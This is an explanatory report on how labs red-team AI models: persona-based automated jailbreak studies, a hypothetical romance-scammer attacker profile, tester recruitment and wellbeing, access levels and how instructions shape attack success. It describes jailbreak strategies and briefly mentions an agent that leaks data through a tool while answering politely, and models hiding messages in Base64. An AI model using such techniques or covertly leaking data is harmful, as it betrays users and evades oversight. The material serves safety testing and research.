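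The companies also use different baselines for what an attacker could do without the new model. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's is the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example. The same answer from a model could therefore look like a large advance at one company and a smaller one at another.

A stronger attacker also requires a stronger red team. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it might someday have to stop attackers more sophisticated than its existing tests could simulate. Those tests included a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as the bounty's hundreds of participants combined. The company built an automated system, compared it with the bounties run on its biological-weapons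 filters between April and September, and declared the goal met in October. The result is impressive, but neither the bounties nor the automated system tests whether a state could bribe an employee or steal the model.

Anthropic has revised its list of attackers several times. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and in May 2026 it rewrote its threshold for novel weapons to better fit its threat model.

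These frameworks cover only a small part of what a red team has to test. OpenAI's covers severe harms, such as an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so it leaves out the man who robs the widow. The frameworks also describe attackers' skill and resources in much more detail than their motives and patience, so a tester asked to play a "low to medium resourced actor" would have to invent most of the character.

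### Does it help to write as somebody?

Two studies by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple tested whether giving automated attacks a character changes the results. Both started from RainbowPlus, a program in which a language model repeatedly rewrites harmful requests, varying the type of harm and the style of attack. Another model judges whether the replies are unsafe, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts it counts as successful.

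In *Persona Teaming* (2025), Deng, Kim and colleagues told the rewriting model to write as a particular person. They created two "experts", a political strategist and a historical revisionist, and two ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. In other runs, the program generated a new character to suit each request. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, responded to them and judged the results.

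The most effective character, the historical revisionist, raised the success rate from 11% to 28%, though nearly three-quarters of the attempts still failed. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 144.1%" comes from this increase, calculated before rounding.

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. The variety scores below come from this second study. A higher score means the requests had fewer words in common.

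| Character | Success on GPT-4o (2025) | Average success on six models (2026) | Variety (2026) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 11% | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Political strategist | 18% | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 23% | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 16.0% | 0.670 |

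Experts succeeded more often in both studies. In the second, the two fixed ordinary users did slightly worse than no character, while the invented ones produced the most varied requests. A team would choose experts to find the most likely way through a model's defences, and add ordinary users if it was worried about what it had overlooked.

The 2026 paper suggests that a stated motive makes attacks succeed, while details such as age, job and family make them more varied. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of either. The experts had relevant skills as well as motives. The revisionist's requests tended to be set in the past, and historical settings were already one of RainbowPlus's attack styles, so some of his success may have come from the setting rather than the persona.

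A higher success rate also doesn't mean a character is realistic. The 2025 paper states that the method isn't designed to imitate how people with these backgrounds would attack a model.

For the second study, the researchers also built a tool that let people write their own characters, and tried it with 11 industry practitioners. Ten of them wrote about themselves at some point, usually mentioning hobbies and background. When they invented someone else, they gave that person skills and expertise, and were more willing to push towards harmful content. One participant said that "writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back". A tester who plays a criminal may therefore do better with a character who is clearly someone else.

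Participants who kept editing the tool's suggestions tended to have more successful attacks, and those who wrote more characters tended to have fewer. One person wrote four characters, made nine further edits and succeeded four times. The person who wrote the most characters made three edits and never succeeded. Eleven participants are too few to be conclusive, and all of them used the character tool last, after practising with two other methods. Still, it would make sense for a team to work longer on a few characters before adding more.

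### A profile of a romance scammer

The man who writes to the widow can now have a full profile. He and all the figures are hypothetical.

| Field | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To get about $2,000 from each victim who believes in the romance | He wants money, so he will abandon a victim or a tool that costs him too much |
| Victims | Adults of any age who use dating sites and have savings | An age limit could hide a model that protects older people but not younger ones |
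| Skill | Experienced at fraud, writes clumsy English, can't program | He needs help with language and volume, not lessons in deceiving people |
| Resources | A laptop, a phone and $50 a month; works alone | He can afford a chatbot subscription but not a programmer |
| Access | An ordinary account with every safeguard on; opens another if he loses it | Anyone can get this, and the test should show whether a ban stops him |
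| Methods | Copies jailbreaks that other people have posted | He doesn't need the skill to invent one |
| Patience | About ten hours, then he tries another model | See the calculation below |
| Success | The model sustains the deception over many messages and helps him ask for money | Honest people also ask for help with love letters, so one affectionate message proves little |

Suppose a scammer can manage 20 conversations by himself and 60 with the model's help, and one conversation in 50 ends in a payment of $2,000. Each conversation is then worth $40 on average, and the 40 extra ones are worth $1,600. If he values his time at $10 an hour, he could spend up to 160 hours getting past the safeguards before the effort outweighs the gain. But if he could switch to a less protected model for $100 in fees and effort, he should give up after ten hours, so the cost of switching limits his persistence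 more than the expected gain does.

A tester who plays the fraudster should also stop after about ten hours. If she has failed by then, the lab's model is probably not worth his effort, though he may still use another model to rob the widow. A real lab would replace these guesses with information from fraud investigators and its own records of banned accounts.

### How a profile goes wrong

The scammer has no nationality because giving him one would mostly encourage the tester to imitate an accent, whereas his clumsy English affects what he asks the model to do. A team that relied on the cliché of the foreign scammer with poor English could miss one who writes well, and might recommend a filter that treats honest foreigners as suspects. The risk of stereotyping grows when a model writes the profiles. Deng and colleagues admit that their generated characters could be fairly stereotypical,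 and one practitioner thought that most of the requests sounded like outsiders describing a group. The 2026 paper recommends describing a person's circumstances rather than a group's supposed traits, and reporting the characters who failed as well as those who succeeded. Otherwise readers can mistake the results for a ranking of identities by criminal ability.

Testers can also make the malicious user too skilled, because they are often highly skilled themselves. Suppose a security specialist plays a romance scammer who can't program. She spends three days writing software to get around a filter, and succeeds. The weakness is real, but the scammer would have given up by the second day. She should record which steps were beyond his abilities and assign the finding to a more capable attacker. If she files it under romance fraud, the lab may work on blocking a route that no romance scammer would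 take, while easier routes stay open.

A red team that copies last year's attacks is working from real cases, but records of banned accounts describe only the people the lab caught, using the models available then. The scammer may not have changed, but a new model can change what he can do. If an agent could carry on 2,000 conversations for him while he slept, and victims paid at the same rate, he would make $80,000. He could then hire a programmer, which would make half of the red team's profile of him out of date.

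## Choosing, preparing and protecting the testers

Somebody now has to play the romance scammer. A fraud investigator knows how scammers write, a member of the lab's staff knows what the safeguards check for, and a woman who once lost money to a scammer remembers which messages she believed. Each would find things the others missed. But the investigator may never have tried to jailbreak a model, the staff member works for the company that wants to sell the model, and the woman may find it unbearable to play a scammer.

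### Who can play the part

Labs draw their testers from five overlapping groups. The table gives what is typical of each group, and plenty of individuals will be exceptions.

| Testers | Knowledge | Independence | Secrecy | Cost | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Know the model and its safeguards, but often not the crime | Low, since the lab employs them | Easiest to keep | Salaries | May know too much to play a novice |
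| Outside experts | Know one field deeply | Higher, though the lab picks them | Requires an agreement with each person | High per hour, unless they accept prestige or free use of the model instead | Good for skilled attackers |
| Contractors | Varies with the firm | Limited by the hope of more business | Depends on a second company | Often less than a permanent team | Varies with the person the firm sends |
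| Crowdworkers | The lab usually can't tell | Little stake in the lab's reputation | Hardest to keep | About $1.50 an attack in 2022 | Good for casual users |
| Members of targeted groups | Know how the harm looks to its victims | Depends on who recruits and pays them | Depends on how the lab recruits them | Modest pay, but possible distress | Good for recognising harm, less certain for imitating attackers |

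A lab's own staff are the easiest testers to find. Gillespie and colleagues point out that these employees usually have secure jobs but may not be able to refuse a red-teaming task or raise concerns in public. They understand how models work, but few have training in languages, history, law or ethics. Social media companies had the same problem when they first relied on their own employees to judge harmful content, and they often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced.

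OpenAI recruited 41 outside testers for GPT-4, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and chose them for their research or experience, mainly in 13 fields that included nuclear risks, disinformation, economics and healthcare. That is about three people per field, so OpenAI's findings on a given danger may have depended on a few specialists. Gillespie and colleagues put the total at more than 50 and say that most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse of online services. They add that companies often offer such experts prestige, free use of the model or job opportunities instead of money. Experts who want to be invited back have a reason to avoid embarrassing the lab.

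Experts also have to learn how attackers get past a model's safeguards. When Anthropic worked with biosecurity experts in 2023, it taught them how to jailbreak its models. Otherwise, a refusal might only have shown that the expert didn't know how to jailbreak the model. Microsoft needed less of its experts' time when it tested the raw version of GPT-4. It gave a small group of national-security specialists access to the model, then interviewed them about the risks they saw.

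Anthropic had earlier used crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 American crowdworkers tried to make chatbots say harmful things. Most of them earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. They produced 38,961 attacks, for which Anthropic paid them at least $60,000. Engineers and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold.

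About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the size of the crowd is misleading. Some testers reused one sentence with a word or two changed, which makes sense when pay depends on finishing quickly. Others asked about weapons or drugs, and the researchers couldn't tell whether those testers knew enough to judge the answers. Nobody asked for malicious software, although the models' training data included some computer code. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff found successful types of attack that the crowd had missed.

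The crowdworkers didn't represent the range of likely attackers either. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, about two-thirds had a degree, twice the national share, and none was under 25, so bored teenagers, one likely kind of attacker, were missing. But Anthropic also needed many examples to train its models to avoid harmful answers, and a few experts could not have written the 38,961 that the crowd produced.

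A small lab that can't afford its own red team may hire a specialist security firm or a data-work company, often one with workers overseas. Gillespie and colleagues warn that outsourcing makes it harder to trace who did the work and to protect them. A contractor may also move from subject to subject. *Organization Matters*, for example, lists the field of one 22-year-old outsourced red teamer as "Depends". Volunteers cost even less. For the 2023 event at DEF CON, the organisers removed enough technical barriers for novices, and even children, to take part. But the volunteers relied on the companies for access to the models, and on the companies' goodwill to act on the results.

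People in groups that a model might insult, or that criminals target, can notice harm that others overlook. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a study of people who work with harmful content, quotes a red teamer who said "you don't want a team full of white guys testing the feature", but who added that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself can have a long-term effect. The best tester for a particular harm may therefore be the person it hurts most. Gillespie and colleagues add that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become exploitation.

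For the romance scam, a lab could pair the fraud investigator with a member of staff, and ask the former victim to judge the messages instead of writing them. It could then give a few crowdworkers ten hours each to see whether amateurs could repeat the pair's results. This would cost more than using staff alone, but it would test what the attacker in the profile could do, who has neither a fraud investigator's training nor a colleague at the lab.

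### The auditors that six companies agreed to hire

In all these arrangements, the lab usually chooses the testers and decides what to do about their findings. A White House accord of 29 September 2026 might change this a little. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, but the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists SpaceX instead of xAI.

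Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December. It's unclear from the title whether the auditors will do any red teaming, because "monitor" could mean attacking the models or reading the results of the company's own attacks.

An auditor who never attacked a model could still check how many people tested it, what they knew about the harm in question, and whether the company fixed the problems they found. This would help because "our red team tested this model" can mean almost anything. But each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has some of the same incentives as an outside expert who wants to be invited back.

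### Helping to create the harm

A red teamer has to think of a threat, put it into words and coax the model into making it worse, whereas a content moderator reads threats that strangers wrote. Gillespie and colleagues quote a red teamer who suggested the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." To imitate malicious people well, a red teamer may first have to study them. One person in Zhang and colleagues' study read white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers used language, then brought that language back to the team.

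Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that taking part in this way carries risks that reading does not. They describe two ways in which it might do harm:

- Moral injury is the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, fail to prevent or witness something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. A tester who spends a day persuading a model to encourage violence may feel that she has done something wrong, even though she did it to prevent violence.
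- Self-discrepancy is a gap between how people see themselves and how they want to be, or think they ought to be. A tester who thinks of herself as kind may be disturbed to find how easily she can write as a cruel man.

Much of their evidence comes from other settings. American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those who hadn't, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen. Slaughterhouse workers also suffer more depression and anxiety. These comparisons support the idea that doing harm can be worse for a person than seeing it, but killing someone in war is very different from sending text to a computer, as red teamers do.

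In an experiment closer to red teaming, Slater and colleagues asked people to give electric shocks to a woman who existed only in virtual reality. The participants knew she wasn't real, yet they showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones when she communicated only by text. So knowing that nobody is getting hurt doesn't fully protect someone playing the part. However, the experiment shows only that pretending to hurt someone is stressful, not that it causes lasting injury. It also differs from some red teaming because the virtual woman played a victim, while a chatbot that helps to write a scam is more like an accomplice.

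### What testers have said about the work

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 content workers and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023. They report that the better people were at red teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for making it produce something harmful. Both of Pendse and colleagues' mechanisms would predict this. One red teamer found it easier to work from a prepared list of requests, because "I didn't come up with this". The material was just as unpleasant, so the relief seems to have come from not having written it.

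Only nine of the people surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red teaming. Most of them also moderated content or labelled data, so it is hard to tell which job caused their problems. Across the whole survey, sleep was on average between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who spent more hours with harmful content slept worse. The red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on it, while most people in the survey spent 30 to 40.

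The researchers later showed their conclusions to 14 content workers in workshops. The participants strongly agreed that generating or studying harmful content could cause psychological and physical symptoms, but moral injury was among the three problems they agreed with least. Only one participant described themselves as an AI tester, so the results are weak evidence about red teamers either way. Pendse and colleagues treat traumatic distress among red teamers as established, relying largely on this study and on press accounts. In one of these, a newspaper article, Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong describe the "deep emotional toll" of their own red teaming. Such accounts show that some testers suffer, but can't be used to estimate how many.

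Anthropic's crowdworkers, by contrast, enjoyed attacking the models and had no significant negative emotions, according to Ganguli and colleagues, who relied on surveys and informal feedback. The detailed ratings in their paper come from a different task, in which people reviewed attacks that others had written. Fifteen reviewers filled in 49 questionnaires, rating their feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). On average they scored 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for ashamed and 1.73 for attentive. They also left comments such as "These tasks are so fun".

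Anthropic had thought that reviewing was riskier than attacking, but Pendse and colleagues' argument suggests the opposite. Reviewers read conversations somebody else had started, whereas attackers chose their own subjects and could avoid anything that troubled them. Most attacks lasted no more than four exchanges, and people who disliked the work could stop. A professional who has to spend weeks on child exploitation has none of these advantages. The two studies may therefore disagree because the crowdworkers had more control over their work. The crowdworkers who hated the task may also have left before anyone asked them about it.

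### Twenty people attack a stereotype about themselves

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a South Korean experiment that measured testers' feelings before and after they attacked a model. The team, based mainly at KAIST, studied prejudice against graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, which Koreans disparagingly call *jibangdae*. These graduates face discrimination in finding work and even in finding someone to marry.

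The researchers advertised on two online forums, and 117 people offered to take part. Each described how the stereotype had affected them and answered a questionnaire about symptoms of trauma. The researchers excluded seven people who reported any signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or being constantly on guard, and told them where to find counselling. They then selected 20 participants.

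Each participant had a 20-minute lesson on AI bias and red teaming, followed by 45 minutes to make a chatbot produce harmful statements about *jibangdae*. Most chose ChatGPT. They filled in psychological questionnaires immediately before and after the attacks, then had a five-minute breathing exercise, an interview and a debriefing. Researchers with training in counselling watched for distress throughout. Participants earned $38 and would have received the full amount even if they had stopped early.

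The testers made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful and 14 unclear. Many testers drew on their own lives. A private tutor, for example, based an attack on what he had heard about parents who wanted only graduates of prestigious universities to teach their children.

| What the researchers measured | Change after the attacks | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | <0.001 |
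| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | <0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No clear change | – | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | No clear change | – | 0.708 |

The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. It shows how consistently people changed, not how many points they changed by. If the changes followed a bell curve, an effect of 1.08 would mean that about 86% of people became more distressed, and an effect of 0.47 would mean that about 68% thought less of their group. The p-value is the chance of a change at least this large if the task had no effect.

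The results for distress and negative emotions are strong for a small group. The fall in collective self-esteem is much less certain. Its p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers made ten comparisons, counting the parts of that scale, so this result could easily be luck. The fall came from participants' sense of how other people valued their group and of their own worth as members. Their private opinion of the group didn't clearly change.

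The interviews help explain the numbers. One woman said of the chatbot's insults that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because the model had learned from what society writes. Another was angry that her attack had worked so well. A man whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of repeatedly trying to make the model call him inferior. Others felt relieved when the model refused, and one said she agreed with its reasons for refusing. A woman who invented experiences for her attacks felt guilty about lying, perhaps the clearest sign of moral conflict in the study.

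Five of the 20 testers reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended further support. One of them had a pounding heart and found herself accepting the model's insults instead of questioning them. Nobody later reported lasting distress.

Most participants were nevertheless glad they had taken part and willing to do it again. Fourteen thought 45 minutes was too short. Participants described pride in their skill, a more critical view of AI, and satisfaction at using painful experiences to protect other people. Some felt both hurt and proud, which fits the stable scores for individual self-esteem. A tester's enthusiasm is therefore poor evidence that the work isn't harming her.

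One participant believed that people who hadn't experienced the stereotype couldn't ask such deep questions. The experiment can't confirm this, because no outsiders attacked the same models. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. That supports using group members to recognise harm, but doesn't show they are better than outsiders at provoking it.

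Without a control group, the causes of the distress are also uncertain. Participants might have felt worse because they created the insults, because they read them, or because they had just done 45 minutes of hard work. They rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10, and those who found the task more frustrating tended to have a larger rise in negative emotions. A second group that only read the conversations would have shown whether playing the attacker made a difference. The study is good evidence that this kind of red teaming is upsetting, but it doesn't test Pendse and colleagues' explanation of why.

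It is also unclear how far the results apply to other testers. The researchers removed the applicants who seemed most at risk, which probably lowered the distress they measured, but they also looked for people the stereotype had already hurt, which probably raised it. Someone who plays a romance scammer isn't usually attacking her own identity, so she may have an easier time. But a professional does the work for much longer than 45 minutes, and the researchers didn't measure anyone again after the day of the experiment.

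### From consent to later care

Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing protective practices from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, but they didn't test them on red teamers. Kim and colleagues used several safeguards at once and didn't compare them or leave any out, so it isn't known which ones helped. Most of the evidence comes from other jobs, and it is stronger for some practices than for others.

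The first step in protecting testers should be to tell them what they will have to read and write before they agree to do it. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that a job description on the worker's own team was "absurdly vague". Anthropic gave its crowdworkers specific warnings, and Kim and colleagues put a warning in their advertisement and explained the risks by video call before the session. But a warning does little for an employee who can't refuse, so a lab should have other work ready for anyone who declines.

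A lab could copy the questionnaire Kim and colleagues used to screen testers, but they didn't test whether the seven people they excluded would have fared worse than the rest. Screening is also harder at work than in a university experiment, because employees may not want their employer to know about past trauma. Gillespie and colleagues warn that checking on workers' well-being can turn into surveillance. An outside clinician could do the screening and tell the lab only whether someone should avoid a subject. A lab that rejected everyone with painful experience of a harm would lose some of the people who understand it best.

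Testers can also prepare themselves. Conflict photographers talk to colleagues who have worked with similar images, and imagine themselves coping well. They also write down how stress usually affects them, so that they notice it early. The signs vary by person and include drinking more, crying easily, feeling sick and doubting the point of journalism. A red teamer could make a similar list before spending weeks playing a scammer. Kim and colleagues recommend teaching people why models produce biased statements, and cite research in which this knowledge reduced the psychological effects. Their own participants had a short lesson on AI bias, but some still took the model's insults as society's judgment.

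Once the work begins, the lab should limit exposure. Some photographers think of traumatic images as radiation, where the total dose matters. A manager can keep sessions short, alternate disturbing subjects with milder ones, and let testers choose among them. Zhang and colleagues' survey supports this because it found a link between long exposure and poor sleep, although the link is only a correlation. Kim and colleagues cite work on image moderation in which showing pictures in grey reduced the burden without impairing people's judgement, while heavy blurring made risks harder to assess. Greyscale could help someone who tests an image generator, but a tester can't blur a sentence while she is writing it. A prepared list of requests may spare her from inventing it, but then she tests only what somebody else has already thought of.

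Afterwards the tester has to leave the role. Actors call this de-roling, and do it because some of them have had their characters' nightmares or confused a character's thoughts with their own. An actor may think of the character as a separate person, or use a separate room for leaving the role. For a red teamer who works from home, Pendse and colleagues suggest using a different username and chat program for the malicious character. Writing as "he" instead of "I" may also help, though Deng and colleagues warn that this distance may make the results less like real users' experience. These ideas are plausible and take little effort, but the evidence for them comes from theatre practice and a few testers' impressions.

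A debriefing lets testers talk about how the work felt as well as which attacks succeeded. In a study of content moderators by Spence and colleagues, distress was lower among those who talked to colleagues and those who had mental health services available, but using the services was not significantly linked to distress. The most distressed moderators may have been the most likely to seek therapy, and people in good spirits may talk more, so the study doesn't prove that talking helped or that therapy failed. Confidentiality agreements can make such conversations difficult, though Pendse and colleagues suggest that an agreement may cover a jailbreak without covering a tester's feelings about it.

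Debriefing is also a good time to tell testers what their work achieved. Trauma therapists guard against despair partly by seeing each case as part of a larger effort, and moderators felt most motivated when they knew they had helped someone. If a lab has acted on its red teamers' findings, it could tell them which safeguards it added as a result.

Some problems appear only later, so care should continue after the project ends. Kim and colleagues gave participants contacts for free counselling for a week. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, everyone had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers used it, compared with 72% of all respondents. Gillespie and colleagues caution against assuming that workers who don't use support don't need it, because they may stay away out of shame or fear of losing their jobs. Contractors may not be offered support. One interviewee told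 Zhang and colleagues that the well-being sessions at work "are not for vendors".

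## Setting the testers' access and instructions

Suppose two testers play the same romance scammer. One uses a version of the model without safeguards, and it writes every love letter she asks for. The other uses an ordinary account, which the lab suspends on the second day. The first tester has learned what the model can do, and the second what a scammer would get out of it. If their reports don't state which version each used, the lab may think their findings conflict.

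Ahmad and colleagues divide a red-teaming campaign, meaning a test of one system or one kind of problem, into four steps:

1. Choose the testers, based on the threat models and on what the lab still wants to know.
2. Decide which versions of the model or product the testers can use.
3. Give them an interface, instructions and guidance on recording what they find.
4. Sort the findings and turn some of them into repeatable tests.

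Each step depends on the ones before it. A lab that wants to know whether bans stop a romance scammer needs testers who understand fraud, a version with account monitoring switched on, and records of any suspensions. In the fourth step, staff check whether each finding breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave.

### Four levels of access

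Ahmad and colleagues compare four versions that a lab might give its testers.

| Version | Question it can answer | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What could the model do for a malicious user if every safeguard failed? | Whether that user would get past the safeguards |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Does the model refuse harmful requests, and can a tester get around the refusals? | Whether filters and monitoring would stop the requests that the model accepts |
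| Before release, with safeguards in the model and around it | Can a tester get a harmful answer past the model and the filters together? | Whether the lab would notice repeated attempts and ban the account |
| Released product | What happens to a malicious user with an ordinary account? | Anything soon enough to affect the release |

Engineers may have to do extra work to make an early version without safeguards available. A lab can instead train a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how biology experts used one to test their own scenarios for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI calls this expert probing and uses "red teaming" only for attacks on safeguards. A year earlier, Ahmad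 and colleagues had counted testing models without safeguards as part of red teaming.

Testing a model without safeguards can keep a lab from focusing on the wrong risk. If the model forgets a romance scammer's invented job by the third day, better refusals would prevent little romance fraud. If it keeps the story consistent for weeks, the lab still has to find out whether a scammer could get that help from the finished product.

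Test results can differ greatly depending on whether safeguards are in place. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model was far better than the older Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its cybersecurity filters detect such requests and pass them to Opus 4.8.

A test with only some of the safeguards doesn't show how well they all work together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the main model alone and warns that they measure only one layer of protection. Suppose 10% of a scammer's jailbreaks get past the model's refusals and 10% get past a filter. If the two fail independently, 1% of the jailbreaks get past both. If the same jailbreaks get past each one, the figure is 10%. The lab can't tell which is the case by testing each layer separately. For biology, OpenAI tries to avoid shared weaknesses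 by training the model's refusals separately from its filters.

Testing can also be an ongoing project that isn't tied to one release. The UK's AI Security Institute began one in May 2025, attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models that are already public or ready for release. It provides helpful-only models and confidential information when a question requires them, under strict security. A leak is the obvious danger, but Ahmad and colleagues also note that testers often have research or business interests of their own, and that early access gives them an advantage over competitors.

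### What the GPT-6 Astra testers could see

Testers of the same version of a model may see different amounts of its inner workings. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, four private firms tried to jailbreak it through a special programming interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI calls this "grey-box" access. In much of the company's internal red teaming, testers could also use the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning before an answer) and the confidential policies behind the safeguards.

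The internal searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. The four firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. Better access may explain the difference, but so may the methods and the amount of searching.

Grey-box access also changes what a result means. A grey-box tester can find out which safeguard stopped her, while a scammer who sees only a refusal doesn't know whether to reword his request or open another account. Compared with results from an ordinary account, her failure is therefore better evidence of safety, but her success is weaker evidence that the scammer would succeed.

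The system card's figures for effort are harder to interpret. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated testing used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU, or almost 23 years on a single chip. That figure covers only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the attackers, and doesn't show how many different ideas the attackers tried. OpenAI also doesn't say how many people at the four firms took part or how many hours they worked. Anthropic's 150 hours with biosecurity experts in 2023 was a much smaller effort, but the figure is easier to understand.

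### Exploring freely or following a scenario

A lab that wants to discover new risks usually gives testers open-ended instructions. For a more structured test, it specifies the subjects, the threat models and the form of the report. OpenAI's campaign for its o1 models was partly structured. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (OpenAI, 2024) lists the campaign's subjects as jailbreaks, planning real-world attacks, the natural sciences, and broader topics such as AI research.

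Red teamers have found model behaviors that they might well have missed if given a narrow scenario. GPT-4's testers discovered that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which led OpenAI to study whether one model could hide a message for another to read. GPT-4o's testers found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. That ability would interest a fraudster, but a tester whose instructions covered only scam messages would have had little reason to look for it.

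A fixed scenario is better for comparisons. If ten testers pursue the same goal before and after a fix, the lab can see whether the fix made the goal harder to reach. When testers explore freely and nobody reports fraud, the model may be safe or nobody may have tried. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against treating a lack of findings as proof of low risk, particularly when testers had little time or access.

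### The interface and the record

Ahmad and colleagues describe three interfaces, each suited to a different part of testing the romance scam. The ordinary product shows testers what the scammer would experience. A programming interface lets a tester send the same request 500 times. A feedback platform can display several answers side by side, with set questions about them, which helps when the lab wants many comparable judgements.

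Results from one interface may not apply to another. For example, OpenAI's thresholds for acting against an account vary by product, so a method that works through the API may get a ChatGPT user banned.

If the model can take actions, the tester also has to check what it did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that answers politely while leaking data through one of its tools. Someone who read only the conversation would conclude that the agent had behaved well.

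A basic record includes the exchange, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reason for it, as in the fictional fraud test at the start. Ahmad and colleagues expect records to become more detailed as conversations get longer and models use more tools. For the romance scam, a tester should also note the model version, the interface, which safeguards were on, and anything the model did outside the conversation. With a system like Fable 5, she should record which model answered, if she can tell.

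The tester should also record her failed attempts and how long she spent. Otherwise, a jailbreak that took 500 attempts looks the same as one that worked immediately, although a scammer would have found only the easier one. OpenAI asked the firms testing GPT-6 Astra to submit every step of each attack so that its staff could reproduce it.

### How 228 exercises instructed their testers

Instructions can affect what testers find even when everything else stays the same. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 automated. Their instructions differed in thirteen ways:

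- **The task:** how specific the subject was, which system testers attacked and by what route, and whether testers also judged the answers.
- **The text:** its length, its examples and its definitions of harm.
- **The testers:** the expertise they needed, their reward, and whether they worked at the same time.
- **The rules:** permitted conduct, limits on time and other resources, the form of the report, and how the organisers measured success.

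Instructions varied so widely that two teams could test the same system for the same harm with almost nothing in common between their instructions. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", while other organisers named one risk and divided it into categories. Human testers usually received a list of prohibited actions, whereas models acting as attackers were often told that no law or ethical rule applied to them. Exercises also differed in length, with some taking 30 minutes and others two weeks.

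### Testing 45 sets of instructions

To measure the effect, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions written for people, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. They had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For physical harm, the broad version named only that category, the middle version named loss of life, and the narrow version added a specific request about a poison.

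An attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 requests from each set. A standard program then prompted it to revise the requests based on the target's answers. The researchers ran 22,500 of these attacks on five open-weight models and got 20,812 usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each answer from 1 to 10 for harmful compliance, and the researchers counted 6 or more as a successful attack.

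| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the risk | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Instructions with examples had about 50% more successes than those without. The effect of detail was much smaller, at no more than 2.2 percentage points. All four properties had a statistically significant effect, though the effect of definitions was barely significant (p = 0.042). Long instructions had the highest raw success rate of the three lengths, but short ones did better once the researchers accounted for the other differences.

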